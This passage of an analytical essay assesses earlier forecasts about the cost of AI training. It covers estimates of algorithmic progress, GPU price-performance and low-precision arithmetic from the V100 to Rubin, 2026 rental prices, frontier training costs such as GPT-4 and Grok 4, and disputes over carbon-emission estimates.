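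The highest recent estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which is explicitly about catching up. For each level of capability, it follows the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Both had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less without being unusually good. The commenter expected that removing the two models would bring the result much closer to earlier estimates. A rate that depends so heavily on two inefficient models shouldn't be used to forecast the frontier.

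Better evidence about the frontier itself came in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The compute figures he disclosed support this, since some of the 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. The fivefold difference overstates the algorithmic gain if Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently. But the Claude models were better than an earlier leading model and took less compute, so algorithmic progress did more than reduce the compute needed to repeat old results.

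Kaplan's term covers more than most of the estimates in the table. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, because the companies test text prediction on different data and the index scores came from different test settings, but they show that an estimate based only on text prediction can miss a large part of the improvement.

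Progress in pretraining may have sped up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, examined results OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The measure was log-perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of text, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase. It fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster. More compute also lowers perplexity, so this isn't an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. Radar Digital reports that broader measures of capability have not accelerated as much, and researchers don't agree on why.

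### Gains that appear only at large scale

The most serious challenge to the estimates comes from Thompson's own group at MIT. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024. Thompson, who supervised the project, co-wrote both papers.

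The researchers trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Including other researchers' figures for innovations the group had not tested, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

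Gundlach and colleagues think the missing gains appear only at larger scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

The gap widens because the two networks follow power laws with different exponents. Suppose that an LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power of 1.3 to match its performance. Whenever the transformer's compute grows 1,000-fold, the LSTM's must grow about 8,000-fold, so the transformer's advantage becomes about eight times larger. Someone who measures the advantage once a year while budgets are growing will see what looks like steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody invents anything new.

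Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They calculated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM, made up of three parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352.
- DeepMind's correction to the balance between model size and training text, which mattered more as models grew, accounts for 3.7.
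- Everything else accounts for about 2.6.

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and DeepMind's correction account for 88% of the gain. The total gain works out to 2.1 times a year, compared with the 2.8 times that Ho and colleagues found. Part of that difference comes from the dates used, because a 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years would be about 2.5 times a year.

The rate of progress therefore depends on what the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. If compute stopped growing, their efficiency relative to LSTMs would stop growing too.

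*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post that draws on this work, likewise attributes much of the historical gain to the transformer and DeepMind's correction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the usual equation, in which efficiency multiplies compute, as conclusively refuted. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them.

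"Conclusively" is too strong, because the result for 2023 depends on extending a power law about 100,000-fold beyond the data. The largest networks in the MIT experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Thompson and colleagues took the same kind of risk with ImageNet in 2020. An earlier version of the MIT paper gave a total gain of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, compared with 3,360-fold in the revision. The revision stops at a smaller compute budget, which explains part of the change, but the estimate's sensitivity is still a reason for caution. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since researchers have put less work into scaling them than into scaling transformers.

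Another weakness is how the MIT researchers treated data. Based on other studies, they credited better data with at most a threefold gain, and they left it out of their 3,360-fold total. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data between 2019 and 2025, which would more than account for the remaining 6.5-fold gap between the MIT total and the 22,000-fold estimate. The gain appeared at small scale, so it didn't depend on a large compute budget. But it may be smaller for frontier models. Patel and Han point out that large models can absorb more bad text than small ones, which have little capacity to waste, and that filtering too strictly leaves large models short of text to train on.

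Their result for model design fits the MIT paper better. A 3.7-fold gain in six years is small, and Patel and Han think the newer designs are valuable mainly because they prevent failures that occur in large training runs but not in small ones. For example, the numbers inside the network can grow out of control, or the chips can run out of memory. Much research on model design has gone into solving these problems. It may save little compute in a small experiment but make a run of 10²⁶ FLOP possible.

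Others think small improvements add up to more than the MIT group allows. One commenter on the LessWrong post lists techniques that Chinese developers have published in recent years. These include Muon, a newer method of adjusting a network's parameters, which the commenter says gives about a twofold gain by itself. The commenter also cites a gain of more than tenfold, without distillation or synthetic data, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. One benchmark is limited evidence, but MIT's list of innovations ends in 2023 and would miss anything newer.

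The past year's progress is harder to explain with a purely scale-dependent account. Epoch AI observes that capabilities have kept improving without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than old inventions becoming more effective at larger scale. Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models also suggest that scale isn't the only source of progress. A company that makes better models while staying below 10²⁶ FLOP must be finding new improvements or better data, because the gains can't come from extra scale.

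Scale dependence also distorts an estimate more when the comparison goes further back. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many improvements depend on scale, but guesses that AI companies compare each new method with the one they were using a few months earlier. Compute budgets change little in that time, so the distortion is small. This defence works for a company's internal measurements but not for the historical estimates, which compare models across a decade in which compute grew enormously.

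### Did algorithms make up for slower growth in compute?

To check Lohn and Musser's forecast, we can multiply the growth in compute by the improvement in algorithms. Between 2012 and 2018, compute on the trendline grew about 11.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year by the AlexNet measure, so effective compute grew about 20-fold a year. Since 2020, compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow about 4-fold a year to keep effective compute growing at the old pace.

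The estimates fall on both sides of that figure. If algorithms improved by a factor of 2.8 a year, effective compute grew by a factor of 14 a year, which is slower than before but still very fast. If they improved by a factor of 6, it grew by a factor of 30, faster than in the period that Lohn and Musser thought was ending. But if Erdil and Besiroglu were right that image-recognition algorithms had been improving by a factor of 2.5 a year, the old pace would have been higher, at a factor of 29 a year, and algorithms would have needed to improve nearly sixfold a year to match it.

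Lohn and Musser's claim that algorithms were unlikely to offset a slowdown fully is therefore still arithmetically defensible, but they were less successful at conveying how much algorithms would contribute. Even at the MIT paper's rate of 2.1 times a year, algorithmic progress combined with fivefold annual growth in compute multiplies effective compute more than tenfold a year.

The historical rates don't directly show how much algorithms would have improved if compute had grown much more slowly, because researchers measured them while compute was growing quickly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the gains up to 2023 would have been far smaller without that growth, and algorithms would have been a poor substitute for compute. Lohn and Musser's judgement would then look better than the headline estimates suggest.

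Compute also affects how quickly researchers find improvements, because they need it to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. Under this formula, with the same labour and a tenth of the research compute, progress would run at about 35% of its former speed. The exponents are assumptions, but few researchers would dispute that less compute slows progress.

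This also weakens Lohn and Musser's case for prioritizing talented researchers over computing power, because researchers need computing power to improve algorithms. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

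## Did computing get cheaper faster than the forecasts assumed?

Computing got cheaper faster than either group of forecasters assumed. Renting Lohn and Musser's petaFLOPS-day cost $450 in January 2022 and about $75 in September 2026, even after a year of steep price rises. But a sixfold price drop is small compared with the growth in compute that both groups projected, so correcting the hardware assumptions changes their conclusions less than one might expect.

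### What the forecasters assumed

Thompson and colleagues priced every future training run "on current hardware", though they had evidence that a dollar would buy more computing later. They credited better hardware with a sixfold gain between AlexNet in 2012 and NASNet-A in 2018, which means that hardware doubled in speed about every 2.3 years. In their 2020 paper, they also noted that computing per dollar had historically grown about as fast as computing per chip. They likewise measured past improvement in algorithms but left further improvement out of their projections.

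They did give a reason for expecting less from hardware: they thought specialisation was bringing diminishing returns. Much of the earlier gain had come from moving from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then to chips such as Google's TPUs. They thought longer-term gains would need wholly different machines, perhaps analog, optical or quantum ones.

Lohn and Musser allowed for falling prices, but wrote that the price of computation had not decreased since 2017. They cited a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware and the unchanged rental prices of GPUs on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Unchanged rental prices are weak evidence, because customers usually get cheaper computing by moving to a newer chip. Lohn and Musser also compared newer and older chips, and calculated that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5% more computation per dollar than the V100, released in 2017.

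The paper's projection assumed that compute per dollar would double every four years, or every two years in the fast case. The paper rightly noted that there was little good research on the question. Epoch AI lists an earlier estimate of 4.4 years, so four years was not an unusual assumption.

They also wrote that manufacturers had recently made chips faster mainly by lowering the precision of the arithmetic, and that this was "quickly reaching practical limitations". They warned that prices might rise if demand for chips exceeded supply.

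### Why price-performance is hard to measure

Measured price-performance depends on how researchers count both the operations and the dollars.

The price can be the purchase price of a chip or the hourly rate for renting one. Rent also covers electricity, buildings, networking and the cloud company's profit, and it changes quickly with demand. Purchase prices are steadier, but they depend on who is buying. Google designs its own chips and pays a manufacturer to make them, so Epoch AI prices them at roughly what they cost Google. On that basis, the TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. A company renting the same TPU from Google would see a much smaller advantage.

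Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number about three. Neural networks work surprisingly well with the coarser numbers, and a chip can process more of them at once because they take up less circuitry and memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that chips with special support for 16-bit arithmetic ran it about eight times faster, on average, than 32-bit arithmetic. A price series that counts only 32-bit operations, such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026), leaves out this speedup. According to that series' notes, real training may be faster than the chart shows.

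Developers also achieve only part of a chip's advertised speed, between 20 and 70% in training according to Epoch AI. This share can fall as chips improve, because a processor has to wait when its memory can't deliver data fast enough. Memory speed has doubled only about every four years, while arithmetic speed has doubled every 2.3 years. If a new chip's advertised speed is ten times higher but developers achieve 35% of it instead of 50%, the real gain is sevenfold.

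### The measured trends

Epoch AI has published several estimates, which differ because it made these choices differently.

Its 2023 study counted 32-bit operations and used release prices where available, or otherwise cloud rents minus an assumed 40% profit margin. It found that price-performance for machine-learning chips had doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 2.9 years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) found a slower rate, equivalent to doubling every 2.6 years. That measure includes each GPU's share of the cost of the server around it, so it is closer to what a buyer has to pay.

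The newest estimate covers the chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, weighted by spending. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%, doubling about every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster looking at the data in mid-2024 could have concluded, as Lohn and Musser did in 2022, that progress had stalled.

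In this last estimate, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This removes most, but perhaps not all, of the gain from lower precision. Nvidia's GB300 is no faster than the GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic, yet its measured performance per dollar is about a third higher, probably because it is unusually fast at 4 bits.

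Lohn and Musser's central case, a doubling every four years, is growth of 19% a year, and their fast case, a doubling every two years, is 41%. All three measured rates are well above the central case and scattered around the fast one. As a rough cross-check, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports training compute growing fivefold a year and training costs growing 3.5-fold, which implies that each dollar bought about 43% more compute every year.

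### From the V100 to Rubin

Following one manufacturer's leading chips shows where the gains came from. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | Announced or released | 32-bit | 16-bit | Lowest precision offered for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | 125 (16-bit) |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 310 | 310 (16-bit) |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 1,980 (8-bit) |
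| GB200 | 2024 | 90 | 2,500 | 10,000 (4-bit) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) |

Most of these speeds come from Epoch AI's hardware data, which also lists the same 16-bit speed for the B300 of 2025 as for the GB200. The Rubin figures are from Wccftech. Manufacturers' own figures can overstate the speed of a chip in training. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, for example, gives speeds twice as high as those in the table, but they apply only when half the values in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip, which is rarely true in training.

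Over nine years, chip speed grew 8-fold in 32-bit arithmetic and 32-fold in 16-bit arithmetic. It grew 280-fold if developers can train at the lowest precision each chip offers. Progress therefore looks slow or spectacular depending on which precision is measured.

The V100 shows that "lower precision" covers both fewer bits and specialised circuits. Its ordinary circuits did 16 trillion 32-bit operations a second and about 31 trillion at 16 bits, so halving the bits doubled the speed. Its tensor cores, circuits built to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, raised the speed to 125 trillion, another factor of four, according to Nvidia (2019).

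The 32-fold gain at 16 bits came from putting more and better tensor cores on GPUs, which counts against Thompson and colleagues' expectation that this kind of specialisation was nearly exhausted. The analog, optical and quantum machines they thought would be necessary have not taken over AI training.

### Was lower precision nearly used up?

Lohn and Musser's 5% figure for the A100 is correct only for 32-bit arithmetic. The A100 did 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second for $2.94 an hour on Google's cloud, and the V100 did about 16 trillion for $2.48. In 16-bit arithmetic, at the same prices, the A100 gave about 2.1 times as much computation per dollar as the V100. Developers were already training in 16-bit arithmetic, and Lohn and Musser mention that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers for GPT-3.

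The paper's starting price was also a 16-bit price, though this isn't stated. It used $450 for 57 hours, or about $8 an hour, for 420 trillion operations a second, which is roughly the 16-bit speed of four TPU v3 chips. The paper therefore combined a 16-bit price with a rate of improvement measured at a different precision, and that rate made hardware look stagnant.

They knew that Nvidia's latest chips trained two to three times faster than those of 2017, but they attributed this to lower precision. The speedup seems to have another cause, since the table shows that the A100 was 2.5 times faster than the V100 at the same precision.

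The forecast that precision savings were running out was premature. The H100, released later in 2022, supports 8-bit training, which doubles its peak speed again. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3, its large 2024 model, in 8 bits. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips support 4-bit training, and the company has increasingly designed its chips around low precision. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin is only 1.6 times faster than the GB200 at 16 bits, but 3.5 times faster at 4 bits.

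It's less clear how much of the 4-bit speed developers will get. Some steps still need higher precision, and using too little precision can make a model worse or training unstable. A technical post, *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), guesses that Rubin systems will run most existing workloads 1.5 to 2 times faster than the previous generation, not 3.5 times. A speedup of 1.5 to 2 times would be close to the improvement at 16 bits.

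Lohn and Musser were right that the gains from lowering precision are finite. Precision has halved twice, from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and it can halve only twice more before reaching a single bit. Of the 280-fold gain between the V100 at 16 bits and Rubin at 4, a factor of 32 needed no reduction in precision, and a factor of about 9 came from Rubin's extra speed at low precision. If low-precision training stops improving, gains like those in the 16-bit column could continue, but the largest gains in Nvidia's announcements would not.

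### Prices in 2026

Faster chips also cost more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's customers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Its estimates imply a price of about $37,000 for a GB200. In 2025 dollars, a GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, the P100, did at launch. But it delivers about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

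Epoch AI's purchase prices stop at the end of 2025, and rents have risen sharply since then. The Chinese financial site CFi reported in *B200 Rents Soar 94%* (June 2026) that the hourly rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, was rising from $2.63 to $5.10. One-year contracts for the older H100 had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. Cloud companies had sold all their on-demand capacity, and a customer ordering 1,000 GPUs faced a wait of 12 to 15 months.

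By September, the B200 was priced at $6.75 on Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, according to *AI Chip Shortage Makes Even Nvidia's Old H100 Scarce* (Jeong Seung-pil, 2026). The H100 had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28, even though it was four years old, because companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips were renting H100s instead. The cloud company Nebius then raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

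The price of renting an H100 depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the price in actual deals with specialist cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate that same week was $3.53, or 29% higher.

The next table shows the cost of one petaFLOPS-day, calculated from each chip's rental price and peak speed. It uses the Google Cloud prices that Lohn and Musser quoted for the two older chips and Ornn's September 2026 prices for the others.

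| Chip and date of price | Rent per hour | Cost at 32 bits | Cost at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2021 | $2.48 | $3,800 | $480 |
| A100, 2021 | $2.94 | $3,600 | $230 |
| H100, September 2026 | $3.28 | $1,200 | $80 |
| B200, September 2026 | $6.75 | $2,600 | $74 |

Training at 8 bits would halve the last two 16-bit figures, to about $40 and $37. At 32 bits, renting a B200 in 2026 is only about 30% cheaper per operation than renting a V100 was in 2021.

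Lohn and Musser's warning about rising prices was therefore correct, though it took more than four years to come true. At the B200's earlier rent of $2.63, a petaFLOPS-day at 16 bits cost about $29, so the price of computing on that chip rose about 2.6-fold within months. Neither their central case nor their fast case allows for a swing that large. But the rise followed a much larger fall, and it happened because customers wanted more computing than suppliers could provide, even at higher prices, so it doesn't suggest that cost was driving developers away.

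Even at the higher rents, the fall from $450 to $74 means that compute per dollar doubled every 1.8 years on average. In Lohn and Musser's central case, the price would have been about $200 by September 2026, and in their fast case about $89. The comparison may overstate the fall a little, because $450 was a list price from a large cloud company and the 2026 rents come from a trading platform.

### How far does hardware move the forecasts?

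The training run that Thompson and colleagues priced at $100 billion would cost about $8.5 billion at the B200's September rental price, if the chips ran at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would cut that to a little over $4 billion. Part of the drop from $100 billion comes from the lower precision, since the price they used for computing matches that of 32-bit arithmetic on a V100.

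This is a large error in the price, but hardware closed only a small part of the 100,000-fold gap they described. Cheaper 16-bit computing has provided about a 12-fold gain, roughly a fifth of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

The 2022 revision is more vulnerable to falling computing prices. Its $1 billion run would cost about $85 million at September 2026 rental prices, or about $210 million at 40% chip utilization. Several companies could easily pay that, so cheaper hardware alone would have made the revised curve's target affordable.

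Lohn and Musser were too pessimistic about hardware, but correcting for this hardly changes their forecast, because the trendline is so steep. A sixfold fall in price delays their projected costs by about nine months, and 8-bit training delays them by another three or four. In a footnote, they had already considered compute per dollar doubling every year, faster than any of Epoch AI's measured trends, and found that a training run on the trendline would still cost more than US GDP by the end of the decade.

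Hardware improvement matters more at the pace that training compute has actually grown. With computing per dollar growing 49% a year, a dollar buys about 7 times as much after five years, while fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by about 3,000. Developers therefore had to increase their spending more than 400-fold to make up the difference, so their costs rose as the skeptics had warned, even though chips got cheaper.

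## Did the money and energy needed become prohibitive?

The money and energy needed did not become prohibitive for the richest companies. The most expensive training run with a usable public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, cost about $490 million, roughly 100 times as much as GPT-3. Emissions from the largest runs grew even faster than their cost, although the skeptics' best-known critics, a group mostly at Google, had predicted that emissions from training would soon level off and then shrink.

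### What GPT-4 cost

Developers keep using their chips after a training run ends, so the cost of the run shouldn't include the chips' full price. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts only the value the hardware loses during training. It assumes that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones come out, and estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million. At that rate, the hardware would lose about $64 million in value over a three-month run if the chips were new, or about $47 million if they were a year old. The paper's own estimate of GPT-4's training cost, including energy, is $40 million.

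Cost estimates vary widely depending on what they include. *Report on frontier model training* puts the rent for GPT-4's final training run at about $60 million, but the model's total cost at $500 million.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware value lost in the final run, plus energy | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Rent for the final run, on a long contract | $60 million | *Report on frontier model training* |
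| Hardware value lost over the whole of development | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Total cost, inferred from public information on spending and investment | $500 million | *Report on frontier model training* |
| Purchase of all the hardware | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest, though both come from the same paper and describe the same model. Sam Altman's figure of $100 million is between them. The hardware figures exclude staff costs, which made up 29 to 49% of total development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

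Lohn and Musser priced only the final run, at cloud rental rates, so their forecast can be fairly compared only with the top two rows. Cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as those from Cottier and colleagues' preferred method, but they grew at nearly the same rate.

### From GPT-3 to 2026

Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably the best estimate of GPT-3's training cost. The cost of the largest runs then rose roughly tenfold by GPT-4 in 2023 and tenfold again by Grok 4 in 2025. The blogger Masley cites Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*.

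That is close to what one would have predicted by extending a simple trend. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If GPT-4's cost of $40 million had grown at that rate, it would have reached about $310 million by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. At Epoch AI's more recent growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, it would have reached about $740 million.

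The trend may not have continued into 2026. Most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That much compute would cost about $210 million at September 2026 rental prices if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. If Vladimir Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's next model is right, training it would cost about $3.2 billion on the same assumptions.

Some people in the industry overestimated these costs. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two. Public estimates show no run that had cost even $1 billion by December 2026. Outsiders could have missed a $1 billion run, but a $10 billion run would have been hard to hide. Cottier and colleagues were more cautious and expected the largest run to pass $1 billion around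 the start of 2027, which is still possible.

Thompson and colleagues have a worse record. They warned in 2020 that deep learning must improve without more computing power or stagnate, which was wrong as written. Developers used about 1,600 times as much compute for Grok 4 as for GPT-3, paid about 100 times as much, and got a much better model. Thompson and colleagues' revised price for a 5% error rate on ImageNet, $1 billion, is only about twice what xAI spent on Grok 4. Paying $1 billion for an image classifier would still be absurd, but companies will pay far more for a model that can do thousands of jobs than for a better score on one test.

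### One model and a whole fleet

Lohn and Musser wrote that spending $13.25 billion on a single model, as much as the search for the Higgs boson cost, "seems improbable in the near term". They were right. Almost five years later, the most expensive known training run has cost about one twenty-seventh of that.

Companies were willing to spend such sums on AI. Their fleets of chips, which train many models, run experiments and serve customers, cost far more than a single training run. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. At the roughly $30,000 that customers paid for an H100 in 2023, that many chips would cost about $6 billion, or 12 times the estimated cost of the run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if current trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million chips, with hardware costing $200 billion in total.

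Total spending is larger still. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. At that rate, Nvidia's customers spend as much on its data-centre products about every 11 days as the Higgs search cost in total. Over a year they would spend about $430 billion, close to the $450 billion that Lohn and Musser give for a year of the Apollo programme.

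Lohn and Musser's figure for Apollo, 2.2% of GDP a year, may be too high. Epoch AI puts NASA's whole budget at the peak of Apollo at 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion today. Using the lower figure brings the date in Lohn and Musser's forecast forward by only about three months.

Epoch AI also estimated that a government with an Apollo-scale budget of $244 billion a year for three years could carry out a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On the compute trendline, the largest run should have been four times that size by July 2025.

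It's less clear that AI earns enough to pay for the fleets. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by Masley's figure, so a company with that audience could easily recover the cost of a single training run as expensive as Grok 4's, with 54 cents from each user. Covering a year of Nvidia's data-centre sales would take nearly $480 from each. This comparison is crude, since AI companies also sell to businesses and ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot, but it shows how much larger the market has to be. Investors and older businesses such as advertising also fund part of the construction because they expect AI to make money. If it doesn't, cost could still slow the growth of computing.

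### Prohibitive for universities

Training frontier models did become unaffordable for most researchers. Strubell and colleagues had warned of this in 2019, when the costs were far smaller. They found 4,789 training jobs, run over about six months, in the logs of one of their own language projects. Training one model cost between $52 and $175 in rented computing, but the whole project cost between $103,000 and $350,000. They wanted governments to fund shared computing centres for academics, partly because researchers with good ideas but no access to large machines would otherwise have to work on something else.

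Lohn and Musser also worried that a few wealthy laboratories would dominate the field, and advised policymakers to make sure researchers with small or moderate budgets could still contribute. By 2023, a final training run could cost $40 million, and Cottier and colleagues concluded that only a few large companies and government institutions could afford to work at the frontier. Costs did exclude people, as the skeptics predicted, but not the laboratories leading the field.

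Cost affected decisions at rich laboratories too. Thompson and colleagues report that when DeepMind built a system to play the video game StarCraft II, its researchers tried only one design for an important component because training the alternatives would have cost too much.

### A month of New York City's emissions

In the 2021 magazine article, Thompson and colleagues wrote that training an image classifier with a 5% error rate would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. The 2020 paper put the figure at 10¹⁰ pounds of carbon dioxide, about 4.5 million tonnes.

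They converted computing to carbon emissions using figures from a study by Strubell and colleagues. In that study, 64 V100 chips and the rest of their servers drew about 12,000 watts, or 188 watts per chip. Strubell and colleagues multiplied the power by 1.58 to account for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, then assumed the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

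A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 185 billion V100-hours. It would use 55 terawatt-hours of electricity and emit 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide under these conversions. The carbon dioxide estimate is about five times the published figure. Rounding can explain the gap, since Thompson and colleagues printed every quantity in the table as a power of ten.

The conversions can be checked against estimates for Grok 4. According to Masley, Epoch AI estimates that training it used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 154,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Strubell and colleagues' figures would imply about nine times as much electricity for the same number of FLOP. They would also imply about eight times the emissions, even though xAI's Memphis data centre ran largely on gas turbines, which are dirtier than the average American grid.

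At Grok 4's rate, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would still emit about 3 million tonnes, two-thirds of the figure in the 2020 paper. The paper's comparison with a month of New York's emissions was therefore reasonable for a run of that size. The weak point was the size itself, which Thompson and colleagues lowered to 10²⁶ FLOP in the 2022 revision. The projected emissions then fell to 10⁸ pounds, or about 45,000 tonnes, which on the same scale is about seven hours of New York's emissions.

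Training Grok 4 emitted more than three times that amount, and this didn't stop xAI. A high price deters developers because they have to pay it, but most of the harm from carbon emissions falls on other people, so a run can be environmentally harmful without being prohibitive. In 2020 Thompson and colleagues listed environmental harm alongside hardware and money as reasons nobody would carry out the projected runs, but they didn't explain what would make developers take emissions into account.

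Electricity is a small part of the cost. It accounted for 2 to 6% of development costs in the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely. At the 12 cents per kilowatt-hour that Strubell and colleagues used, Grok 4's electricity would have cost about $37 million, under 8% of the total.

### The 88-fold error

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) wrote the main reply to the carbon claim, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. They open with the New York comparison and write that Thompson and colleagues had extrapolated from "what turned out to be faulty estimates in another paper" (by Strubell and colleagues).

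Strubell and colleagues got one estimate badly wrong. Google had found a translation model called the Evolved Transformer through neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out thousands of network designs. They estimated that this search had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The true figure was 3.2 tonnes, so the estimate was 88 times too high.

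*Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022), a post on Google's research blog, explains the difference. Strubell and colleagues had no access to Google's equipment, so they assumed older graphics chips in an average American data centre, which made the estimate about 5 times too high. They also assumed that Google had trained every candidate at full size, when it had tested the candidates on a much smaller task and scaled up only the winners. That assumption inflated the estimate by another factor of 18.7.

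Thompson and colleagues repeated this mistake. Their 2020 paper cites the Evolved Transformer as an "extreme example" that took more than two million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. Those numbers match Strubell and colleagues' estimate of 274,120 hours on eight GPUs, costing $0.9 million to $3.2 million. In the same table, Strubell and colleagues also estimated a cost of $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's own chips. Correcting that estimate for the smaller task used in the search lowers it to a few thousand dollars.

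But this error doesn't affect the $100 billion figure, which Thompson and colleagues calculated from their ImageNet curve and the hourly rent of a V100. They calculated the carbon figure from the same curve and the V100's power consumption. Neither calculation involved the search for a translation model. Patterson and colleagues were right about the Evolved Transformer but wrong to present their correction as a refutation of the larger forecast.

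The 2022 revision, which appeared five months after Patterson's post, still gives two million GPU-hours for the Evolved Transformer. Thompson and colleagues added a footnote defending their decision to count a search as part of training, which is reasonable, but they didn't correct the size of the search. The footnote also means that searches for image classifiers may have raised some of the estimates behind the ImageNet curve. Any resulting error would come from different searches, and nobody has shown that those figures were 88 times too high.

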